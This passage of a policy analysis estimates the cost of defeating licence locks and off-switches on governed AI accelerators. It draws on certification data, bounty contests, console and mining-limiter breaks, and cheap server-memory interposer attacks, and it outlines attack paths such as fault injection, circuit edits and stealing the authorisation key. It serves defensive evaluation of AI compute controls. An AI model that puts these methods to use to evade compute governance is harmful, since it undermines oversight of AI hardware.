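These percentages are too low. The software searched the US National Vulnerability Database for each product but found a matching entry for only 684 certificates, 13% of the total. Of those 684 products, 362 had a known vulnerability, just over half. That share is probably too high for the archive as a whole, since a product with a known flaw is more likely to have an entry. When the researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand, 89% were correct.

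Smartcards, the products most similar to a chip's licence lock, are almost absent from the database. The study found only two distinct vulnerabilities in them, ROCA and Titan, affecting 23 certificates. Smartcards account for 32% of all certificates, according to *Chain of trust*, or roughly 1,700 in an archive of this size, so the known failure rate was a little over 1%. EUCLEAK then affected about 80 certifications. Some of them may overlap with ROCA's, because both flaws were in Infineon chips, but this one discovery could have raised the known rate to around 6% without any chip becoming weaker. Janovsky and colleagues think the study's count is low because the smartcard industry tends to report its flaws elsewhere, and they left smartcards out of the rest of their analysis.

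Among the remaining products, those evaluated more strictly tended to have milder vulnerabilities. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two rankings are unrelated. The level of vulnerability analysis had a correlation of −0.34 with the average severity of a product's vulnerabilities, but only −0.08 with their number. Evaluation may well have prevented some of the worst flaws, although firms that apply for a high level may simply build better products. Many of the vulnerabilities were ordinary software errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, so the result is stronger evidence for trusting a certified licence program than for trusting a certified enclosure.

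Vendors can also fix a certified product through a maintenance update, without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 updates to products with known vulnerabilities. One, issued three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that were already public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual to tell users to keep it switched off, advice that the holder of a governed chip would ignore.

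These figures count only breaks that someone chose to publish. University groups and security firms publish because it brings them recognition or customers. A state or criminal group that can read the keys of a rival's security chips has strong reasons to keep that secret. Researchers also tend to attack things they can buy cheaply and in quantity, such as security keys, rather than accelerators that cost €30,000 and may be under export controls. Governed AI chips could therefore have fewer published breaks than smartcards even if they were easier to break.

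### Certified products with no public break

Defenders of certification can fairly point out that most certified products have no known break. Even Anderson, a critic of the evaluation system, writes that the best modules in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack.

How much a clean record is worth depends on how hard people have tried. Let q be the chance, before looking at the record, that a product has a serious flaw, and p the chance that someone would have found and published the flaw if it existed. If nobody has published one, the chance that the product is flawed is

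q(1 − p) / (1 − qp)

Suppose q is 50%. If hardly anyone has examined the product and p is 10%, silence lowers the chance of a flaw only to 47%. If several capable teams have worked on it and p is 80%, the chance falls to 17%.

The IBM 4758's hardware is near the favourable end. It was a prestigious target, IBM had documented its design unusually well, and a skilled group spent years on it. According to Anderson, its successor, the 4765, was not hugely different, so some of this confidence carries over. The sealed computers from Private Machines are nearer the other end, because little is public about how they work. A new governed accelerator would start with p close to zero.

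Infineon's library is a warning against setting p too high. The library was in very widely used products, ROCA had already embarrassed the company in 2017, and TPM-FAIL and Minerva drew attention to timing leaks in signature calculations in 2019. Yet the flaw behind EUCLEAK was not published until 2024.

### How far to discount a certificate

The cost of extracting keys from the IBM 4758 did not depend on the cost of defeating its enclosure, which shows why a certificate should carry no weight for functions outside its boundary. Estimates have to include a separate cost for attacking the parts the certificate doesn't cover, including later updates.

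For functions inside the boundary, the budget derived from the score is the price of the cheapest attack the laboratory knew about. The estimator should also price an attack that the laboratory missed, and EUCLEAK is the best-documented basis for doing so. At the earlier rate of €260,000 a year, one expert working full time for 32 months would cost about €690,000, and the equipment brings the total to roughly €700,000. By comparison, the half-year version of path C with a rented machine came to about €1 million for a holder who already had the accelerators.

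The cost of the first break therefore falls by only about 30%, but the cost of repeating it falls much further. Path C takes €25,000 of labour and machine time per accelerator, whereas a EUCLEAK-style attack would take at most a day of a technician's time, or about €1,000. These figures come from a single case involving a small security chip, and measuring signals from a hot, fast accelerator could be considerably harder. They apply only if the lock depends on a secret inside the chip.

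The estimator must then estimate how likely the second price is. The known failure rate for smartcard certificates, around 6%, is a minimum. Claiming 90% confidence in the score-based price assumes that the true rate is below 10%, which would mean the public has already found more than half of the affected certificates. The history of Infineon's library makes that hard to believe. A reasonable starting point might be a 25% chance of a missed attack when the attacker is a company, and 50% when it is a state with its own secret research. Both numbers are judgements that can't be confirmed from any archive.

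The most persuasive evidence for lowering the estimates would be a published design that capable outsiders with access to samples and documentation had attacked for years without success. A fresh evaluation by a different laboratory would also help. Further certificates from the same laboratory for the same library should carry almost no weight. An old library, a secret design or a block that appears in many other products should raise the estimates.

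The correction matters most for large fleets. Suppose each of the holder's 100,000 accelerators has its own licence secret. Repeating path C on all of them, at €25,000 each, would cost €2.5 billion, which is more than RAND's $1 billion budget for a top-priority state operation. If a missed attack cut the cost to €1,000 each, the total would be €100 million, about a tenth of that budget. Given an even chance that certification missed such an attack, there is an even chance that the state could afford to unlock the fleet.

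## Measuring resistance with red teams and bounties

The most direct way to find out whether certification missed an attack is to pay people to look for one. A maker or regulator can hire a red team, a group that attacks the product as an adversary would and is paid whether or not it succeeds. It can also offer a bounty, which it pays only if someone succeeds.

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the cost of breaking the chip. If a red team unlocks an accelerator for $2 million, an attacker with the same skills and access shouldn't need to spend more. Failure is harder to interpret. When nobody claims a bounty, the chip may be strong, or the people who could have broken it may have chosen to work on something else.

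### Reading a bounty as a price

Schechter argues that if someone claims a firm's reward for the first working attack on a product, the cost-to-break is at most the reward, because a criminal could have bought the attack from the same person for the same money. To establish a lower limit, the firm has to pay for every distinct flaw reported, fix each one and continue until the reports stop. By then, anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward should have done so.

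Schechter's example is the encryption company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking its keys. The method suits a mathematical puzzle because anyone with a computer can work on it. With a chip, the lower limit holds only if enough skilled people know about the offer, can get samples and have no other buyer who would pay more. The last two conditions may not hold for a governed accelerator, since each sample costs about €30,000 and a state might pay much more than the maker.

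An unclaimed prize also means less than its size suggests, because entering is a gamble. Someone who expects to spend c, and has a chance w of winning a prize R, can expect a profit only if

w × R > c

A team with a one-in-four chance of winning a $20,000 prize has no financial reason to spend more than $5,000 on the attempt. If nobody claims the prize, the estimator can infer that breaking the protection costs more than roughly $5,000, not $20,000.

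Schechter suggests starting with a low reward and raising it over time. The person with the cheapest attack can't hold out for long, because the person with the second-cheapest would claim the reward first. Ozment (2004) treats this scheme as an auction and sets out fundamental problems with it. An auction for governed chips might have too few bidders. If one laboratory could break the chip for $300,000 and the next best needed $2 million, the first could wait until the reward had almost reached $2 million. The estimator would then estimate the cost at more than six times its true value.

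### The Raspberry Pi contests

The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small processor for embedded devices, made by Raspberry Pi and sold for about a dollar. Its secure boot feature can restrict it to software signed with a particular key, so it is a rough stand-in for an accelerator that checks for a signed licence.

According to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip*, two well-known specialists tested the security features before launch. The company then opened a public contest on 8 August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. It offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory within a month. Samples were plentiful because the conference badges contained the chip, and the title of Raspberry Pi's *30000 badges and still no hack* suggests there were about 30,000 badges.

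When nobody claimed the prize, Raspberry Pi doubled it to $20,000 and extended the deadline to 31 December. It then received four valid entries, according to its *Security through transparency*, and paid all four in full, although the rules promised only one prize. Hextree, a security firm the company had commissioned separately, found a fifth attack. The equipment classes below follow ENISA's scale.

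| Attacker | Type of attack | Class of equipment | Fixed in the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Non-invasive, voltage fault | Standard | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Non-invasive, voltage fault | Standard | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Semi-invasive, laser fault | Home-built | Yes |
| IOActive, a security company | Invasive, focused ion beam | Specialised or bespoke | No |
| Hextree (commissioned) | Non-invasive, electromagnetic fault | Specialised | Yes |

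The attackers later published a joint account, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025). IOActive's method was incomplete because it recovered the stored bits only in combined pairs. Courdesses had to make technical compromises to build a laser system on a limited budget. He released the manufacturing files in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (2025), written under the name courk, so that others could build it too. Commercial laser stations typically cost up to $150,000, though Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* mentions effective alternatives from about $10,000.

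Raspberry Pi's results don't include what each winner spent, but labour alone could have cost more than the prize. Muench described his entry as a multi-month project with many dead ends. At the €5,000 a week assumed earlier for an expert, three months of full-time work would cost €65,000. His award is therefore evidence of what he would accept for the attack, but it doesn't show what the attack cost to develop. An attacker also might not have been able to buy it for $20,000, because someone willing to sell to the chip's maker may refuse to sell to a foreign intelligence service.

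The first month without a winner was also weak evidence, because a 30-day contest can't reveal much about attacks that take several months to develop. Raspberry Pi raised the prize and extended the deadline at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered more.

The company still learned a lot for $80,000 in prizes. It found that it had overestimated how well the chip's detectors worked, how hard it was to cause several faults reliably, and how costly and complex laser attacks were, even though specialists had tested the chip before launch.

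Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced a redesigned chip in July 2025, about seven months after the contest closed. The new chip blocked every attack in the table except IOActive's, which the company planned to address by advising customers to store secrets differently. Raspberry Pi withdrew its remaining stock of the old version, but it had already sold more than half a million boards and had found no workaround for two of the flaws. Schechter's lower limit depends on fixing each flaw, which is much harder in hardware. If a contest exposed a flaw in the wiring of a governed accelerator, the maker could correct the next batch, but the holder of the old chips would still have a working attack.

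The second contest began at the same time as the redesign and had a narrower target. Entrants had to recover an encryption key through a side channel, such as the chip's power use or timing. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* offered $20,000 to the first person or team to do this. After almost six months without a winner, Raspberry Pi switched off one of the main defences to make the attack easier. It later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026). We can't tell whether the prize went unclaimed because the encryption is strong or because the bounty was too small. One reader commented under the announcement that it was "way too low" to attract people with the necessary skills.

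In September 2026, Ledger Donjon, the security team at a company that makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, used a laser to extract a secret from the redesigned chip. The team's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory equipment at about $250,000. The attack would not have qualified for the second contest, which accepted only side-channel attacks, so an estimator who followed only the contest would have missed it.

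Such an attack could cost less than the $250,000, because Ledger's team used a well-equipped laboratory and had no need to find out whether a cheaper one would do. The team can also use the equipment on other products. It used a laser to break the security chip TROPIC01 too, and the chip's maker, Tropic Square, confirmed that every production version in use was vulnerable.

Another of the team's targets was the wallet card sold by Tangem, a competitor of Ledger. The card contains a Samsung chip certified to EAL6+, a high Common Criteria level. According to The Hacker News' *Laser Attack Resets Tangem Wallet Passwords on Cards That Can't Be Patched* (2026), the attack took long preparation and a laboratory worth about $250,000, but then worked on every card the team tried, in about two hours each. A prize for the first success would have reflected the preparation and equipment, but not how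 quickly the attack could be repeated.

Tangem replied that a thief can't tell whether a stolen card holds $50 or $50 million, so the laboratory would be a poor investment. That argument doesn't apply to someone holding 100,000 identical accelerators, who knows what the chips are worth before trying to break them.

### What larger bounties and brokers pay

Phone makers offer much more than $20,000. According to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Apple raised its payment for a full exploit chain (a series of flaws that together take over a device) to $2 million in 2025. The prizes for business systems are closer to Raspberry Pi's. Entrants at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2026 received $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws, an average of about $27,600 each, according to the organisers' report, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026).

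Bounties compete with brokers, who buy flaws from researchers and resell them to people who want to use them. *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* gives an example in which a broker resells a flaw for ten times what the researcher was paid, and argues that the only limit on the resale price is what the final buyer will pay.

The price also depends on what the buyer gets. *What Is a Bug Worth?* distinguishes between a flaw, a tested way of using it, and a complete working attack. Bounties mostly pay for flaws. The buyer of an attack on governed chips would want a procedure that technicians could follow on thousands of accelerators, and turning a single demonstration into such a procedure might take far more work than finding the flaw.

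No current bounty is close to the amount at stake in the running example. Replacing the holder's 100,000 accelerators at €30,000 each would cost €3 billion, about 1,500 times Apple's $2 million bounty.

### Why states are missing from the results

A state that found a way to unlock its accelerators would have little reason to claim a prize. It would gain a trivial sum and warn the maker, which could then fix the flaw in later chips.

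Contest rules also exclude some of the relevant attackers. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) barred residents of Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other places, but not China, as well as anyone restricted by sanctions or export controls. The company also planned to publish the winners' names and countries, although winners could object.

The record of other consumer devices can't replace red teams and bounties. Apple's Secure Enclave, the part of an iPhone that protects its keys, has largely withstood attack in recent years, and supporters of on-chip governance cite it as a precedent. Rohlf (2024) objects that an adversary would invest far more in getting round export controls than in unlocking a phone, because it matters far more. He concludes that designers should assume an adversary will find and use any flaw in the mechanism. This may be too pessimistic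 about flaws that are very hard to find, but he is right that the Secure Enclave's record is weak evidence of how a governed chip would hold up against an attacker with a much larger budget.

A red team run by a friendly state is the nearest available substitute for an attack by a hostile one. CNAS recommended in 2024 that the US Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security set up a red-teaming programme for AI chips. Together with flexible export licences, the programme would let the government introduce on-chip governance in stages. Government specialists could try classified techniques that no bounty hunter knows. But they might keep the results secret, and another country would then have to trust their claim that the chip was secure.

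### A test programme for a governed accelerator

A programme for the licence-locked accelerator could begin with two red teams. The open-design team would receive the circuit layouts and the firmware's source code, while the closed-design team would receive only what a customer gets. The difference between their costs would show how much of the chip's resistance depends on secrecy. If the closed-design team needed $4 million and the open-design team $1 million, theft of the files would reduce the cost-to-break by $3 million. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to be open source so that outsiders can check it for backdoors, in which case only the open-design result would matter.

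Each team's total budget could rise in stages from $100,000 to $1 million and then $10 million. The last two amounts match RAND's budgets for a cybercrime syndicate and a standard state operation. At the earlier rate, $10 million would pay for 38 expert-years of labour, about 150 times the three person-months that ENISA recommends for testing a new chip. No realistic programme could match the $1 billion budget of a top-priority state operation. Because the teams earn their fees even if they fail, they can pursue unpromising ideas that a bounty hunter would drop.

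The sponsor would have to supply the samples, because twenty accelerators cost €600,000, whereas twenty RP2350s cost about $22. Some samples should contain known secrets, as in a Common Criteria evaluation. Others should have one protection switched off, as in the second Raspberry Pi contest. If a team can break the accelerator only with its fault detectors off, the detectors are making the attack harder.

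Two prizes, open to outsiders as well as the red teams, would separate finding an attack from repeating it:

- **First break:** $2 million for running one accelerator at full capacity without a licence, by any method.
- **Cheap repeat:** $3 million for written instructions that let a different team unlock 20 new accelerators for less than €1,000 each. The chips must then run in a server for a month.

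The second prize tests a requirement that Rohlf sets for these mechanisms, that the cost of an attack should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. Twenty chips are enough for a rough estimate of yield. If all n chips still work afterwards, the estimator can be 95% confident that the true yield is at least

0.05^(1/n)

For 20 chips, that is 86%. The holder might therefore still lose up to 14,000 of the 100,000 accelerators, which would do little to deter a state that wanted the other 86,000.

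Both prizes should allow attacks on the licence software and, with the owner's permission, on the servers that issue licences, since the cheapest attack might not target the chip hardware.

Every team should report its results as cost and time. The cost should include labor at normal wages (even for volunteers), the price of buying or renting each machine, and the accelerators ruined. The time should include dead ends, because a new attacker would still have to find the approach that worked.

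The sponsor could publish these figures without the method. Eben Upton of Raspberry Pi wrote, in a reply to a reader of the contest results, that the best balance between secrecy and openness may change as the number of vulnerable devices in use grows. That is a good reason to test governed chips before the first sale, while the maker can still change the circuit.

The programme would cost about $28 million, including $20 million for the teams, €3 million for 100 accelerators and $5 million in prizes. That is a little under 1% of the price of the holder's fleet.

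### How each result would change the estimate

| Result | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The closed-design team breaks the chip | Its spending becomes an upper limit on the first break, even for a company with no inside information |
| Only the open-design team breaks it | Its spending becomes the upper limit for a state, or for anyone else who may have the design files |
| Someone breaks one chip, but nobody wins the repeat prize | The first break has an upper limit, but the cost per chip remains uncertain |
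| Someone wins the repeat prize | The cost per chip falls to the measured figure, and the lock offers little protection for a large fleet |
| Both teams spend their full budgets and fail | There is no new upper limit, but a cheap attack that certification missed becomes less likely |

A very cheap success should change the estimate most. If the closed-design team succeeded in the $100,000 stage, the certificate's score would hardly matter. A success that used almost the whole $10 million would be less informative, because a later attacker might find an easier method.

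How much a failure to find an attack lowers the estimated risk depends on how likely the programme was to find one if it existed. Before testing, the estimator put the chance of a missed attack at 25% for a company and 50% for a state with its own secret research. Suppose the programme had a 70% chance of finding an attack that a company could find, but only a 30% chance of finding one that required a state's secret techniques. By the formula used earlier for products with no public break, finding nothing would lower these chances to 9% and 41%.

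The estimate for a company would then be much more reliable, but the estimate for a state would barely have changed. If government specialists with classified techniques joined the programme and raised the 30% to 60%, a failure would lower the state's figure to 29%.

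## Separating the cost of the first break from the cost per chip

If a state finds an attack that every test missed, the damage depends largely on how much work it takes to repeat. The cost of unlocking N chips is

C(N) = F + N·m

where F is the fixed cost of identification and m is the marginal cost of exploitation, the cost of each further chip. Dividing the cost by N gives the average per chip:

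C(N)/N = F/N + m

As N grows, F/N shrinks towards zero and the average approaches m.

The table below shows this for the three paths of the running example. Path C (the circuit edit) has an F of €1 million and an m of €25,000, based on the earlier estimate with a rented machine. Path B (the repeated fault) uses the EUCLEAK figures, with an F of €700,000 and an m of €1,000. Path A (the shared secret) has the same F as path C and an m of €10, which pays a technician to load the secret onto each chip.

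| Chips unlocked | Path A, per chip | Path B, per chip | Path C, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,000,010 | €701,000 | €1,025,000 |
| 100 | €10,010 | €8,000 | €35,000 |
| 10,000 | €110 | €1,070 | €25,100 |
| 100,000 | €20 | €1,007 | €25,010 |

The three paths cost similar amounts for a single chip, but for the whole fleet, path C costs over a thousand times as much as path A. Making the first break ten times more expensive would add only €9 million to path C's total of €2.5 billion, whereas doubling m would add another €2.5 billion. A state with many chips therefore cares about m and hardly about F. The repeated work costs more than the first break once N exceeds F/m, which is 40 chips on path C and 700 on path B.

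### How long a fleet takes

The time to unlock N chips is

T(N) = T0 + N/(k·r)

where T0 is the time to find the attack, k is the number of workstations and r is the number of chips each one treats per day.

Path C takes 40 hours of machine time per chip, so r is 0.6 chips per day for a machine that runs nonstop. If the search takes two years, the holder has three years left to treat 100,000 chips and needs about 150 machines. Ten machines would take 46 years.

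A holder who needed 150 machines for three years would buy them rather than rent them at €500 an hour. At €1 million each, they would cost €150 million, or €1,500 per chip. Adding €5,000 of labour brings m to €6,500, so the fleet would cost about €650 million instead of €2.5 billion. Path C looked too expensive for RAND's $1 billion operation only because €20,000 of the €25,000 cost per chip was machine rent. The holder would still need some 600 trained operators, and a covert attacker would struggle to hide an order for 150 machines.

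Path B has no comparable bottleneck. If each test bench costs €11,000 and treats one chip a day, a thousand of them would treat the whole fleet in 100 days, so nearly all the time would be spent finding the attack.

### What makes a class break

In a class break, m is close to zero. *Tamper Resistance* applies the term to remote car keys, where reverse engineering led to breaks that notably increased car theft.

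A shared secret is one cause of a low cost per chip (m), as with pay-TV cards. The pay-TV industry's first defence against probing was to load each card with several keys and switch to a new one whenever pirate cards appeared. The pirates' customers then lost their service until someone repeated the attack. The operators couldn't raise m, but each switch made the pirates pay part of the cost of the first break (F) again. According to *Tamper Resistance*, this stopped working when Oliver Kömmerling found a way to read the card's memory, including the keys not yet in use.

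A flaw in the boot ROM can have the same effect. The boot ROM holds the first code a chip runs, and the maker can't change it after manufacture. The original Nintendo Switch used an Nvidia chip with such a flaw, which researchers disclosed in 2018. Prado notes in *Breaking the console* that Nintendo could fix the flaw only in later hardware, so millions of consoles already sold remained vulnerable.

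Sony made an elementary mistake in generating signatures for PlayStation 3 software, which let researchers calculate the private signing key. George Hotz published the key, and anyone could then sign software that the console would accept as Sony's. The key was built into the console's basic checks, so Sony could not easily revoke it.

The maker can also release an official file that removes the restriction, as Nvidia did in 2021.

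### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia's hash-rate limiter is a close precedent for a governed AI chip because it restricted what owners could do with their own processors. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had worsened a shortage of graphics cards, so Nvidia designed the RTX 3060 to mine Ethereum at about half speed. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* gives the rates as 40 to 45 million hashes (trial calculations) a second without the limiter and 20 to 25 million with it. In February 2021, Nvidia told the press that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

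The following month, Nvidia published a test driver that removed the limiter in some configurations. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", according to TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*. It withdrew the file, but other websites already had copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Miners paid nothing for the first break and almost nothing to unlock each card. The maker of a governed accelerator might well have similar internal tools, and one careless release could unlock the fleet unless those tools worked only on specially marked chips.

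Other cards in the series also had limiters, which outside programmers defeated in stages. The program NBMiner restored about 70% of full mining speed. NiceHash, a mining company, later restored full speed on the RTX 3080 Ti, raising it from 85–88 million hashes a second to 117 million, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that by the end of May 2022, NiceHash claimed to have unlocked every card in the series fully or to 90%. An estimator who counted only complete unlocks would have dated the break too late, because a 70% unlock was already useful to miners.

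The limiter did delay full-speed mining. Cibean pointed out in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* that Ethereum was expected to switch soon to a system that doesn't need mining, so the full unlock arrived when it was about to lose much of its value. Nvidia could presumably build something stronger for national security than it did for a shortage of graphics cards, so the limiter is better evidence of how a restriction can fail than of how long one can last.

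### Games consoles

Console makers sell the hardware below cost and earn their money on games, so they also have to defend a device against its owner. The times below for the four older consoles come from a table in *Console Hacking 2010* by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), who broke several of those consoles.

| Console | Released | Time to public break | What it took to unlock another |
|---|---|---|---|
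| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | A doctored saved game |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Cheap add-on hardware, from 2011 |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Free software on a memory card |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | About 4 years | A plug-in device, later software alone |
| Switch | 2017 | About a year | A piece of wire and a USB connection |
| Xbox One | 2013 | About 12 years | Custom electronics and thousands of automated attempts |

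How long a device takes to break depends partly on how much people want to break into it. *Playstation 3 Hacking* argues that the PlayStation 3 went unbroken for so long because Sony let owners install Linux, which was what many hackers wanted. Sony dropped the option from a new model in September 2009, and a commercial unlocking device appeared within a year. Several readers of the article objected that the real motive was piracy.

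A class break may not work on every unit sold. Of 73 million Wiis, bushing and colleagues counted 30 million with vulnerable boot code. When a flaw affects only some production batches, N should be the number of chips with that flaw.

The Xbox One is the best case for the defenders. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which reports a talk by Microsoft's Tony Chen, its designers wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. This was in effect a target for m. Microsoft also made most of the software replaceable, so that breaking one version would not help with the next. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, identifies the boot ROM as the one critical piece of code without that protection.

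Markus Gaasedelen broke the boot ROM and presented the attack at that conference in 2026. It works only on the original model, and Microsoft can't patch it. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, finding reliable settings takes millions of runs, after which about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Assuming each attempt takes five seconds, three million search runs would occupy one console for almost six months, but unlocking another would take about 14 hours on average. The machine can work unattended, so the real m could easily be below $600. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone will build the attack into a small add-on chip, which would reduce m further.

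Even so, a governed accelerator that resisted attack for twelve years, as the Xbox One did, would have outlived its usefulness. F therefore matters little to a state only if the state can afford it and expects to find an attack while the chips are still useful. But the Xbox One is weak evidence that an accelerator could last as long. Kotaku notes that the rival PlayStation 4 outsold it two to one, which may have limited attackers' interest, and a state could assign a large team to the search.

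### Keeping the marginal cost high

Giving each chip its own secret removes path A, but it helps only against attacks that need the secret. Three of the four consoles that bushing and colleagues compared had keys unique to each unit, and hackers broke all three. Unique secrets also create a new risk if the licensing authority has to keep a copy of each one, because an attacker who steals the list can unlock the whole fleet.

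Destroying the chip when it detects tampering raises m by lowering the yield. Let a be the cost of one attempt, y the yield and v the price of replacing a ruined chip. The cost per chip successfully unlocked is then

m = (a + (1 − y)·v) / y

On path C with a rented machine, a is €25,000 and v is €30,000. A yield of 86% gives an m of about €34,000, and a yield of 50% gives €80,000. If export controls prevent the holder from replacing chips, a 50% yield also means that only half the fleet ever runs without licences.

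Some military devices have a small thermite charge packed around the memory. Petrie and Aarne propose permanently disabling the accelerator, which is less violent but has the same purpose. This does nothing against a non-invasive attack that doesn't trip the sensors, and it no longer affects m if the attacker finds a reliable way to switch the sensors off.

A chip's design can also lower r by slowing the attacker down. For example, hard coatings of silicon carbide or boron nitride can force the operator of a focused ion beam to work slowly.

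### The embedded off-switch

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, James Petrie tries to raise m by making the attacker repeat the work thousands of times on each chip. He aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a well-funded covert group.

Each security block generates a random number and sends it out of the chip. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit. The block's usage allowance is zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence adds to it, and each operation reduces it by one. When the allowance is zero, the block stops a small but essential function, such as part of an addition or the routing of data. The chip shuts down unless it keeps receiving permission, because a shielded chip in an unknown place might never receive an order to stop.

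Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks and an attacker needs ten minutes to edit each one. Ten minutes is an illustrative figure that does not come from Petrie. The edits take

10,000 × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes ≈ 69 days

so one machine would spend 69 days on one chip. Treating the holder's 100,000 chips in three years would require about 6,300 machines. At €1 million each, they would cost €63,000 per chip before paying any operators, about twice the price of a new accelerator.

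The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. At one minute per edit, the holder would need 630 machines and would spend €6,300 per chip. Petrie also writes in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that defeating a majority would be enough, which would halve the work.

The effect on yield may matter more than the time. Petrie suggests placing each block's security circuit right next to the logic it controls, so that a slip damages the chip. If each edit has a 99.99% chance of doing no harm, the chance that a chip survives all 10,000 is

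0.9999^10,000 ≈ 37%

If each edit had a 99.9% chance of success, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive. An attacker who could switch off the damaged areas and use the rest could salvage more chips. But circuits on leading-edge chips are finer than most common focused ion beams can edit, so even a 99.9% success rate would be hard to achieve.

Having many blocks gives less protection against repeated faults. If a fault has a 1% chance of opening any one block, opening all 10,000 at once is practically impossible. But if each block stayed open once opened while the attacker kept trying, it would take about 1,000 rounds on average to open them all. Petrie proposes detectors that reset a block's allowance when they sense a fault. These detectors would be essential to the design, and Raspberry Pi found that it had overestimated how well its own detectors worked.

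### One flaw or one key

The 69 days apply only if the attacker has to defeat each block separately. Ten thousand copies of one circuit have the same design errors, so if a mistake let one block accept an old licence twice, the same trick would work on every block of every chip. A program that used only parts of the chip that no block controls would also bring m close to zero, without any laboratory work.

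Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each chip, using different cryptography or none. One variant would store 10,000 secret bits and reveal 50 of them with each monthly licence. After five years, an attacker who had recorded every licence would still need about a year of guessing to forge the next one.

Mixing designs forces the attacker to find more flaws, which raises F but leaves m almost unchanged. If a chip had four designs and a flaw in each cost €1 million to find, the total would be €4 million, or €40 per chip across the fleet. The attack would cost four times as much, not 10,000 times as much. Mixing designs could still stop the attack altogether if the attacker couldn't find a flaw in one of them before the chips became obsolete.

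Stealing the authorisation key avoids the blocks. If the theft cost €5 million and loading the forged licences cost €10 per chip, the holder could unlock the fleet for €6 million, or €60 per chip. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. If there were three parties and each cost €5 million to rob or bribe, the total would still be only €160 per chip, though one incorruptible party could defeat the attempt. He also suggests using a different key for each batch of chips, so that one stolen key unlocks only one batch, but this protection is lost if the authority keeps all the keys in the same vault.

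## Adjusting for cheaper attack tools

All the cost estimates so far use prices from one date. Designers have to finalize an accelerator's circuits well before it goes on sale, and the holder may then run it for five years or more. By then, an attacker can buy tools and read about methods that did not exist when the designers chose the protection.

### Lasers, fault boards and rented machines

Laser tools have become much cheaper. A commercial station can cost up to $150,000, but the RayV Lite, an open-source laser tool presented in 2024, had a target cost of less than $500. Hobbyists can now also use other techniques through open-source boards such as ChipWhisperer, for power analysis and voltage faults, and PicoEMP, for electromagnetic faults.

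Cheap tools don't always match expensive ones. A PicoEMP can disturb a chip, but it gives the operator less control over the pulse than a professional generator does. Courdesses's home-built laser broke the first RP2350, whereas Ledger's team used a far more expensive laboratory on the redesigned chip. Nobody has shown that a $500 laser could break a leading-edge accelerator, whose circuits are much finer than the RP2350's.

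Equipment is also often a small part of the total cost, so making it cheaper saves little. On path B (the repeated fault), free equipment would cut the cost of the first break by less than 2%.

Path C (the circuit edit), by contrast, would become much cheaper if focused ion beam rents fell, because they make up most of its cost per chip. But there is little sign that they are falling. The university rates used earlier, $194 to $500 an hour, straddle the $254 and $325 on NIST's 2013 price list. The comparison is rough because the machines differ and the prices aren't adjusted for inflation. O'Gara and colleagues may still be right that focused ion beams are getting cheaper to buy.

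### Reading a server's memory for under $1,000

The most striking recent prices are for attacks on servers. Many server processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects data even from someone who controls the operating system. It can also sign an attestation, a report certifying what software is running. A governed chip that reports on its own use would need something similar.

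The processor encrypts this data before sending it to memory, but the wires to the memory modules are exposed. An attacker can fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot and reads or alters the traffic. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could learn a protected program's memory access patterns this way. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put the equipment cost at about $170,000, citing that paper. They built their own set-up for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser (an instrument that records digital signals).

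TEE.fail was the third such attack in the autumn of 2025, and a fourth followed a year later. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment cost | Memory | Processors affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon, AMD servers with SEV |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon |
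| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 EPYC |
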